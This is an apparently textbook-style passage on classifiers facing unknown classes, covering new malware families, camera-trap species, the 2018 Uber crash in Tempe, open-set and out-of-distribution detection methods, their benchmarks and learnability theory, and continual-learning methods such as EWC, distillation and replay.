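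### Malware families and wildlife cameras

New malware families appear all the time. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files between September 2023 and December 2024, trained models on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the last 12. In those 12 weeks, 75 families missing from the training data appeared at least ten times each.

The family classifier could predict only the 2,358 families with at least ten training files, so it was always wrong on files from other families. Its accuracy was 68% on the test files that had a family label. It also did poorly on small families it had been trained on, which accounted for many of its errors.

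Joyce and colleagues tested novelty more directly with a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones. They measured its performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how precise the detector is as it catches more of the malware. A perfect score is 1. The detector scored 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 on 2,709 files from new families mixed with 303,000 harmless files. They conclude that new families are harder to detect.

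The comparison overstates the difference because having a smaller share of malware in a test reduces precision by itself. Malware made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the new-family test. At a setting that flags 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.5% of the malware in the full test set, which gives a precision of 99%. If it caught the new families equally well, its precision on the new-family test would be 46%.

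A fairer comparison is with 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had initially detected. The detector scored only 0.572 on these files mixed with the same harmless ones, even though malware was more common in this mixture than in the new-family test. It therefore did much better on new families than on files that had already evaded other defences.

The count of new families is uncertain because the labels can be wrong. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from ClarAVy, a tool that combines the verdicts of antivirus products. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ClarAVy's labels with expert reports on 8,172 Android samples. Among the samples that ClarAVy had assigned to a family, 37% had labels that conflicted with the reports. Such errors can make a new class look like a changed version of an old one. For example, ClarAVy placed 145 samples of Godfather, a program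 that targets banking apps, in Cerberus, the older family from which Godfather descends.

Wildlife monitoring has the same problem. SpeciesNet, a classifier trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species, cannot identify any others. BioCLIP 2 covers over 800,000 species by matching images with names. It still chooses from a list that the user supplies, so it cannot return a species missing from the list even if it learned that species in training. *TerraIncognita* (2025) notes this closed-set bias in models that combine images and text. A longer list would help, but every added name is another possible wrong answer, and no list can include a species that nobody has described.

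*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2 on images from 546 fixed cameras, each with at least six months of data. The main tests assumed the user knew in advance which species to expect at each camera. Even so, accuracy exceeded 90% at only 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at 162.

At each of 20 cameras, retraining the model on all the labelled images so far from that site made it less accurate on the next period, and average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. One reason is that a camera may record no examples of a species for a whole period. Jeon and colleagues blame scarce, unbalanced data and changes in both species and backgrounds. A training method that updated fewer parameters and gave more weight to rare species raised the average to 82.2%, but still on the assumption that the species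 list was complete.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

When a classifier is part of a larger system, a wrong label can cause further errors. On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in its report how the system classified her during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

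The system could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following a traffic lane. The system gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's previous positions.

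| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
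| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman throughout, but each time the system relabelled her, it discarded the earlier positions that showed her crossing the road. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

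A correct prediction slightly earlier could have prevented the crash. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

Besides missing a category, the system relied on a restrictive assumption about how a known class behaves. A person pushing a bicycle is an unusual example of the known class "pedestrian", but even that label might not have been enough, because the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their observed movement to predict that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

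Unlike an ordinary softmax classifier, the system could also label an object as unknown. It applied that label to the woman several times, but then assumed she was standing still. Recognising that an object is unknown makes a car safer only if the car responds cautiously.

The NTSB named the vehicle operator's inattention, rather than the classifier, as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

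Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it does not show which change would have been enough.

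## Detecting inputs from unknown classes

To answer "unknown", a classifier needs a rule for deciding which inputs to reject. The training data contain no examples of those inputs, so every such rule depends on an assumption about them, usually that they differ from the training data in some way the classifier can measure.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave this assumption a geometric form when they formalised open-set recognition in 2013. They called the region far from all the training data open space, O, and argued that assigning a known class to anything in it is risky. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, restate their definition of open space risk:

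R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns a known class and 0 where it rejects the input, and S is the whole space under consideration. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Suppose inputs are single numbers, the training examples fill the range from 0 to 10, and everything outside it is open space. A classifier that accepts everything from 0 to 20 has an open space risk of 0.5, which rises to 0.9 if it accepts everything from 0 to 100.

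A classifier could avoid this risk by rejecting nearly everything, so Scheirer and colleagues minimised it jointly with the empirical risk E, the average loss on the training data:

minimise R_O(f) + λE(f)

The constant λ sets how much training errors count. Raising it tends to loosen the boundaries around the known classes, so the classifier rejects fewer unusual examples of those classes but accepts more of the open space.

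Geng and colleagues call the definition theoretical but useful as guidance. It does not specify how far from the data open space begins. It also measures volume, but the number of errors depends on how often unknown inputs fall in each part of that volume.

The first algorithm built on the definition, the 1-vs-Set machine, starts from a linear classifier, which accepts everything on one side of a plane. It adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only the slab between them. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, object that each class's region is still unbounded, since the slab limits it in only one direction. They make a similar objection to thresholds on class probabilities. A linear classifier becomes more confident as an input moves away from its boundary, so a confidence threshold accepts inputs at any distance. Hein and colleagues' theorem on overconfidence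 implies that ReLU networks have the same problem.

### Five ways to score an input

Most detectors give each input a score that should be higher for known classes, and reject any input that scores below a threshold. Developers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of the known inputs held out of training pass. The detector will then wrongly reject about 5% of later known inputs, provided they resemble the held-out ones and nobody is trying to evade the detector. Setting the threshold this way does not control how many unknown inputs pass.

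**Maximum softmax probability**, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the standard baseline. It scores each input by the probability of the most likely class, which does not show whether the input fits any class well.

**Maximum logit** scores an input by its largest logit. This keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Its weakness is that cross-entropy training does not directly control this level, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities.

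**The energy score**, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines all K logits:

s(x) = T ln[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The table compares the three scores for a classifier with three classes.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
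| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 4.70 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.41 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.67 | −8 | −7.59 |

The softmax score does not distinguish the last two rows, but the other scores do. The second row could be a photograph of a horse and a dog together. Its softmax score is low even though both animals are known classes, but its energy is the highest in the table.

With many classes, the energy score can fail in the opposite way. If a classifier with 1,000 classes gives every class a logit of 3 for one input, the energy is 9.9. If it gives one class a logit of 9 and the rest 0 for a second input, the energy is only 9.1, although the second input looks far more like a member of a known class.

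**OpenMax**, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, adds an "unknown" class to a network that has already been trained. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe it as the first deep-learning approach to the problem. It works in four steps:

1. For each known class, average the logits of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The Weibull is one of three families that extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, uses to describe the largest values in a sample.
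3. For a new input, use the fitted distribution to estimate the probability w that its distance from the class average is abnormally large. Move a fraction w of the class's logit to a new "unknown" logit. OpenMax does this for several top-ranked classes, with smaller adjustments for the lower-ranked ones.
4. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

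Suppose a zebra has logits of 4 for horse, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, and OpenMax adjusts only the horse logit. If w is 0.9, the horse logit falls to 0.4, the unknown logit becomes 3.6, and "unknown" receives 88% of the probability. If the zebra's logits are typical of horses, however, w might be only 0.1, and "horse" would receive 88% instead. The result also depends on how many distances the developer includes in the fit, which the developer chooses without any unknown examples.

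**Mahalanobis distance** ignores the logits and uses features, the internal signals from which the network computes them. If φ(x) is the list of features for an input, μ_c is the average list for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes, then the squared distance is

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The score is minus the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in features that usually vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance if it is in the first feature and 0.25 if it is in the second.

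The accepted region is bounded in feature space, but the matching region of input space may still be unbounded because a network can map very different inputs to similar features. The method therefore may not solve the open space problem. It also fails whenever an unknown class has nearly the same features as a known one.

### Do better classifiers reject better?

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods and reported large gains over the softmax baseline. Vaze and colleagues asked whether an accurate ordinary classifier would do as well. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and treated the rest as unknown, then compared the networks' accuracy on the known classes with their AUROC. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies, used here to measure how well a network ranks known inputs above unknown ones.

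The correlation between the two was 0.95 on the small standard benchmarks. These range from easy digits to the harder TinyImageNet photographs, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets. A larger test avoided this problem by comparing many networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes closely resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

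With longer training, more varied training images and the maximum logit score, the baseline matched the specialised methods and beat the best earlier results on four of six benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. But good calibration on known classes does not guarantee reliable confidence on unknown ones.

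The same work exposed a weakness in how researchers measured difficulty. Openness, a measure from Scheirer and colleagues that Geng and colleagues revised, depends only on the numbers of classes in training, C_TR, and in testing, C_TE:

openness = 1 − √[2C_TR / (C_TR + C_TE)]

Vaze and colleagues designed two ImageNet tests, one to be easy and the other hard. Both had 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so both had an openness of 0.18. They found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance much more than openness did.

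### Current benchmark results

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates near-OOD tests from far-OOD tests. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives examples for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Near-OOD images come from similar but unseen classes, such as those in CIFAR-100, while far-OOD images include digits and textures.

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on OpenOOD and two newer benchmarks, one medical and one industrial. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. Random guessing would score 50%.

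| Score | OpenOOD | OpenMIBOOD (medical) | ICONIC-444 (industrial) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| Maximum logit | 79.5% | 54.8% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| Mahalanobis, late features | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% | 86.5% |
| Mahalanobis, weighted layers | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 93.9% |

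The maximum logit, which had improved results for Vaze and colleagues, did worse than the softmax baseline on all three benchmarks. Energy scored 41.7% on the ImageNet part of OpenOOD, so it tended to rank unknown images above known ones. The comparison did not include OpenMax.

Feature-based methods did much better outside everyday photographs, but the most useful features varied. Layer-weighted Mahalanobis distance combines scores from different depths of the network, using weights fitted to sample OOD data. It was the best method on the medical images but scored only 54.4% on ImageNet. When Krumpl and colleagues refitted the weights on different OOD datasets, the layers with the largest weights changed.

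PRISM avoids choosing a single layer by joining features from several depths into one list. It finds the 512 directions in which the known training data vary most, then multiplies an input's Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of its features that lies outside them. PRISM's results are less likely to come from tuning because its settings were the same on every benchmark, but its developers took the measurements themselves.

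### Why most alarms can be false

Benchmark results often include a second measure, FPR95, which is the share of unknown inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. Across the three benchmarks, PRISM averaged 23.7% and the standard Mahalanobis method averaged 41.4%.

A detector that catches 80% of unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones raises mostly false alarms when unknown inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, it flags 80 of the 100 unknown inputs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If 0.1% of inputs are unknown, only 1.6% of its alarms are real.

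Catching more of the unknown inputs barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be real. If a detector caught 80% of unknown inputs but flagged only 0.5% of known ones, 62% of its alarms would be real. In practice, a threshold that flags fewer known inputs also catches fewer unknown ones. It is hard to set too, because with 1,000 held-out known inputs it depends on the five lowest scores.

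AUROC depends on the distributions of known and unknown inputs but not on how common the unknown ones are, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Without estimates of that share and of the harm from each kind of error, a developer can therefore learn little from a benchmark AUROC about how a deployed system will perform.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the example with 1% unknown inputs, the detector accepts 9,425 inputs, of which 20 are unknown. This reduces the share of unknown inputs among those accepted from 1% to 0.2%. Whether that justifies checking 575 alarms depends on how much time and money each check takes and how much harm a missed input would do.

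### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores cannot fix detectors that measure the wrong thing. A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. Logit-based scores instead measure the classifier's uncertainty among known classes, and feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are unusual. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

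The uncertainty measured by logits can be too high for images of known classes and too low for images of unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, and networks are less certain about these than about other known images. When Li and colleagues used this uncertainty to separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures, an unknown class, as about known images. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, scores based on logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

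To test whether features can reveal unknown classes, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped so much that detection using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They also trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets.

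Even when the useful features existed, the detector could not identify them. Selecting them using the unknown images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** trains the network to give equal probabilities to a set of sample outliers. It improved detection on most of their tests of new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.
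- **An extra "unknown" class** worked only when the training examples for it resembled the unknown inputs met later. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknown examples, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters.
- **Ensembles** measure disagreement among several networks. More training data on the known classes reduces this disagreement, even though just as many unknown classes remain.

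Another way to detect unknown inputs is to model the distribution of known inputs directly, but a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the known inputs gives its highest scores near 0 and lower scores on both sides, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, gives lower scores the farther right an input lies. Because the unknown inputs are on the right, its AUROC is higher, at about 0.92.

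The argument shows that these methods have no general guarantee. They can still work, even though their scores measure something else, when unknown inputs usually have unusual features, as they seem to on many of the benchmarks above.

Li and colleagues attribute an "irreducible" error to overlapping features, but their oracle sets a limit only for linear rules applied to one set of features. Earlier layers may keep information that later ones discard. Krumpl and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis score on features from several depths averaged 92.2%, compared with 87.0% for the standard version. Despite this improvement, the central objection still holds, because nothing in ordinary training makes any layer record what distinguishes a known class from one the network has never seen.

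### What known data can teach a detector

Fang and colleagues ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs from known examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance gets as close as desired to that of the best available detector as the number of known examples grows. The algorithm must do so for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

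Overlap between the distributions of known and unknown inputs rules out perfect detection, because the same input can come from either. It can also prevent an algorithm from learning the best possible rule. Suppose that 10% of known inputs and 10% of unknown inputs fall in a region where they look identical. Accepting inputs in that region as known misses 10% of the unknown inputs, while rejecting them flags 10% of the known ones. If 1% of all inputs are unknown, accepting is better, with an error rate of 0.1% compared with 9.9% for rejecting. If 90% are unknown, rejecting is better, with an error rate of 1% compared with 9% for accepting. The training data contain no unknown inputs, so the algorithm cannot learn from them what share of inputs will be unknown or where the overlap lies.

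Fang and colleagues turn this reasoning into an impossibility theorem. If every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any set of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. They prove a similar result for AUC, so dropping the threshold does not avoid the problem.

Detection can also be unlearnable when the distributions are separate. A second theorem proves this for any set of available classifiers that has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input and has no limit on how many different inputs its classifiers accept. Detection is unlearnable under these conditions even though a finite VC dimension is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning.

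Stronger conditions make detection possible again:

- **A finite number of possible inputs**, together with separate distributions and a rich enough set of classifiers. With one known class, the set must contain almost every possible rule.
- **A finite number of possible known distributions**, together with a compatibility condition. For each known distribution, some single classifier must be close to the best available both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them.
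- **Limits on density**, so that known and unknown inputs together cover the whole input space without being too sparse or too concentrated anywhere. Some available classifier must also make no errors, and the set of classifiers must not be too complex. Regions without known examples then probably belong to unknown classes.

The first condition technically holds for digital images. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images the size of an MNIST digit, so a guarantee that relies on this number being finite has little bearing on a realistic training set.

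*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size large enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep collecting examples until it has enough for the distribution it faces.

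| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Not in general | Not in general |
| Separated by more than a known distance τ | Yes | If the known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| Separate, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | If the known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| Separate, and the known region is convex | Not in general | Not in general |
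| As above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | Not in general, even if the region is limited |

A simple case illustrates the first row. Suppose that known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except at one point, and that every unknown input falls exactly on that point. A perfect rule exists, but no number of known examples reveals which unsampled point it should reject. Garov and Chaudhuri use classifiers that each reject a single point to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is uniformly learnable whenever a perfect detector is available and ordinary supervised learning would succeed with the same set of classifiers. This set has a VC dimension of 1, so supervised learning would succeed, but detection fails.

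The minimum distance in the second row allows a simple algorithm that draws a ball of radius τ around every training example and accepts only inputs inside one of the balls. No unknown input can be that close to a known one, so the algorithm never accepts one. With more examples, the balls cover more of the known distribution, but the number of examples required can be enormous. A ten-dimensional cube contains 10 billion smaller cubes a tenth as wide, and the known inputs might be spread over most of them.

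Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these. That would reconcile the theorems with the benchmark results, but a developer cannot confirm from known data alone that the properties hold. The distance τ, for example, depends on unknown inputs that nobody has collected.

### Models that choose from a list of names

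Vision-language models such as CLIP seem to avoid the problem because they can recognise a class from its name without new training images. CLIP converts an image and each candidate class name into vectors, measures how similar the image's vector is to each name's, multiplies the similarities by about 100, and applies softmax.

Suppose the list contains only "horse", "dog" and "cat", and a picture of a zebra has similarities of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.18 to these names. Multiplying by 100 gives logits of 25, 19 and 18, so "horse" receives 99.7% of the probability. If the user adds "zebra" and its similarity is 0.30, "zebra" receives 99.3%.

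Open vocabulary therefore makes it easier to add a class that someone has thought of, but the closed-world assumption still applies to the list, as it did for BioCLIP 2. Adding "something else" to the list does not reliably fix this, because the model would compare the image with the meaning of that phrase rather than with everything missing from the list. A threshold on the highest similarity works much like the maximum logit score and could fail for similar reasons.

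Li and colleagues found that larger and more varied training sets improve detection, but slowly on the hardest tests. DINOv2, a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% of what they call irreducible error when separating ImageNet from similar unknown classes. DINOv2 learns from images without text, so this is only indirect evidence about vision-language models.

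Large training sets also make the tests harder to interpret. Vaze and colleagues found that the ViT network was better at rejecting unknown classes than its accuracy predicted, but it had already been trained on some of those classes. Training data drawn from much of the web may include most of the classes in any public benchmark, so a model's score there may overstate how well it would detect a new class.

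## Learning new classes without forgetting old ones

A classifier that rejects zebras still has no class for them. Once people have labelled some zebra photographs, the most reliable way to add the class is to train a new network on all the old and new images. When that costs too much, or the old images are too sensitive to keep, continual learning methods update the existing network instead, but they have to limit catastrophic forgetting.

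### Why neural networks forget

Most of a neural network's weights affect its output for many different inputs. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains only on task B. Each training step changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w − η ∇L_B(w)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L_B lists how quickly the loss on task B rises as each weight increases. The loss on task A does not appear in the formula, so the step changes weights that task A depends on whenever doing so lowers the loss on task B. If the training data mixed the two tasks, the gradient would include both losses, and later steps would correct any harm to task A.

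A network can start forgetting old material almost as soon as it trains on new material. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got much worse at first, although both sets included those problems.

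Softmax adds to the problem when new classes arrive. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If a network that has learned cats and dogs then trains only on cows and horses, every image pushes the cat and dog logits down. The network can end up labelling every animal a cow or a horse.

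### Three settings

How much forgetting matters depends on what the model has to do after training. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, in which a network learns the ten digits in five pairs, one after another.

- **Task-incremental learning:** the model receives an image and is also told which pair it comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. It learns a mapping (x, c) → y from the input x and the task c to an answer y.
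- **Domain-incremental learning:** every task has the same possible answers, and the model does not need to identify the task. It might say whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair the digit comes from. The mapping is x → y.
- **Class-incremental learning:** the model has to choose among all ten digits without knowing the pair. The mapping is x → (c, y).

Task-incremental learning is the easiest because a developer can prevent forgetting by training a separate network for each task. The harder goal is to make what the model learns in one task useful in another. Domain-incremental learning is closer to the problem a hospital faces when it buys a new scanner, where the possible diagnoses stay the same but the images change.

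Class-incremental learning is the hardest setting because the model must separate classes that never appeared together in training. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs, and later cows from horses, is never trained to tell cats from cows. It could keep both abilities perfectly and still confuse cats with cows. To choose among all the classes, the network must also work out which task an input belongs to, a problem closely related to novelty detection.

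Real data rarely fit one setting exactly. For example, a hospital may encounter a new disease and install a new scanner in the same month. Van de Ven and colleagues allow for such mixtures, but most benchmarks keep the settings separate.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Its inventors, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reason that a large network can solve a task with many different sets of weights. Some solution to task B should therefore lie close to the existing solution to task A. EWC searches for it by minimising

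L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on task A, Fᵢ is its importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

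The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on w. Everything worth keeping from task A is in the middle term, which is too complex to compute exactly. EWC approximates p(w | A) by a bell curve centred on the old weights, and the Fisher information Fᵢ determines how narrow the curve is for each weight. *Continual Learning* (2020) gives it as

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂wᵢ)²]

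where ŷ is an answer drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight is important if a small change to it would greatly change those predictions.

A network with a single weight w shows what the penalty can and cannot do. Suppose the old task's loss is ½w², lowest at 0, and the new task's loss is ½(w − 1)², lowest at 1. Both losses have a curvature of 1, so F is 1. EWC minimises ½(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w², and setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1/(1 + λ).

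| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Old task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

A penalty strength of λ = 4 leaves the weight at 0.2, which keeps the old task almost intact but leaves the new one with 64% of its initial loss. With λ = 1, the penalty equals the old task's loss, so the result matches training on both tasks together. Even then, neither task reaches zero loss, because the two need different values of the same weight.

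Adding a second weight can remove the conflict. Suppose the new task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and the old task still depends only on w₁. The importance of w₂ is zero, so EWC can leave w₁ at 0 and move w₂ to 1, which solves both tasks. An equal penalty of 4 on both weights would stop each at 1/6 and leave the new task with 44% of its initial loss.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar difference in a real network. They made a series of tasks from MNIST by rearranging the pixels of every image in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning later tasks properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks and its error grew only modestly.

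EWC also let a game-playing program learn several Atari games in sequence, while the same program without EWC never learned more than one. The program also relied on other mechanisms, including a module that recognised the current game and a few weights reserved for each game.

EWC needs no old data, but it stores two extra numbers for every weight: its old value and its importance. A full Fisher matrix would also record how weights interact, but it would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. According to *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019), developers with more than two tasks can store a separate set of numbers for each task or merge the penalties into one. Storing separate sets makes memory use grow with the number of tasks.

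The approximation may also go out of date. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* that importance values describe the network only near the weights it had when they were computed. As later tasks move the weights further away, the old values may no longer identify the weights that matter.

### Preserving old outputs

Distillation constrains the network's outputs and lets its weights move freely. A method called learning without forgetting (LwF) runs the old network on the new task's inputs before training starts and records the results. It then trains the network to learn the new labels while still giving similar outputs for the old classes. In simplified form, it minimises

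L(w) = L_new(w) + α E[KL(p_old(x) ‖ p_w(x))]

The constant α sets how much the old outputs count. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_old ln(p_old / p_w), which is zero when the old and current probabilities match. Suppose the old network labels a photograph of a cow as a dog with 90% probability and a cat with 10%. If the updated network splits the probability between dog and cat 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.23. Both labels are wrong for a cow, but matching the old probabilities helps preserve whatever the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

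LwF stores no old examples. It needs either a copy of the old network or that network's recorded outputs on the new data, plus the computation to produce them. But if the old and new inputs have little in common, the network can match its old outputs on the new inputs and still forget the old task. For example, its outputs on photographs of cows may show little about how it recognises an unusual dog.

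### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes a small sample of old data into later training. Its simplest form, experience replay (ER), adds the loss on examples from a replay buffer to the loss on new data:

L(w) = L_new(w) + L_buffer(w)

The gradient then includes the old tasks again. Old and new classes also appear together, so the network can learn to tell cats from cows. In the one-weight example, a buffer that represented the old task perfectly would bring the weight to 0.5.

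The buffer should be a fair sample of all the data so far, even if nobody knows how much data will arrive. To achieve this, reservoir sampling fills the buffer's M places with the first M examples, then stores the nth example with probability M/n, overwriting a place chosen at random. After n examples, each one has the same M/n chance of being in the buffer.

Buzzega and colleagues combined replay with distillation in a method called DER++. For each stored example, the buffer keeps the label and the logits that the network produced when it stored the example. DER++ minimises

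L(w) = L_new(w) + α E[‖z′ − h_w(x′)‖²] + β E[ℓ(y″, f_w(x″))]

Here h_w gives the network's current logits, f_w gives its probabilities, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The α term compares the current logits with the stored logits z′ for one random draw of examples from the buffer. The β term compares the probabilities with the correct labels y″ for another draw. Stored logits hold information that labels leave out, such as how much a handwritten 2 resembles a 3. But logits stored just after a sudden change in the data can be misleading, and the labels help correct this.

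Buzzega and colleagues report stable results with α and β both set to 0.5. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) still uses DER++ with those values as a baseline. The buffer holds 50 images for Split MNIST and 128 for a series of chest X-rays from four hospitals.

Storing the logits takes little extra space, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and only ten logits. Computation increases more, because each DER++ step processes two batches from the buffer as well as the new examples, which triples the number of images if all three batches are the same size. The main obstacle may be legal, since a hospital that has to delete its patients' X-rays cannot keep them in a buffer.

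### Giving each task its own weights

Parameter isolation prevents forgetting by reserving weights for each task. Let mᵢ be 1 if an earlier task owns weight i and 0 if the weight is free. The training step becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(1 − mᵢ) ∂L_B/∂wᵢ

Some methods prevent forgetting by leaving every weight that belongs to an earlier task unchanged while training on a new one. Progressive neural networks add a new network for every task, so memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks. PackNet keeps a single network, prunes the less useful weights after each task and reuses them for the next. This saves memory, but the free weights eventually run out. If each task kept half of the weights that were free when it started, about 3% would be left after five tasks.

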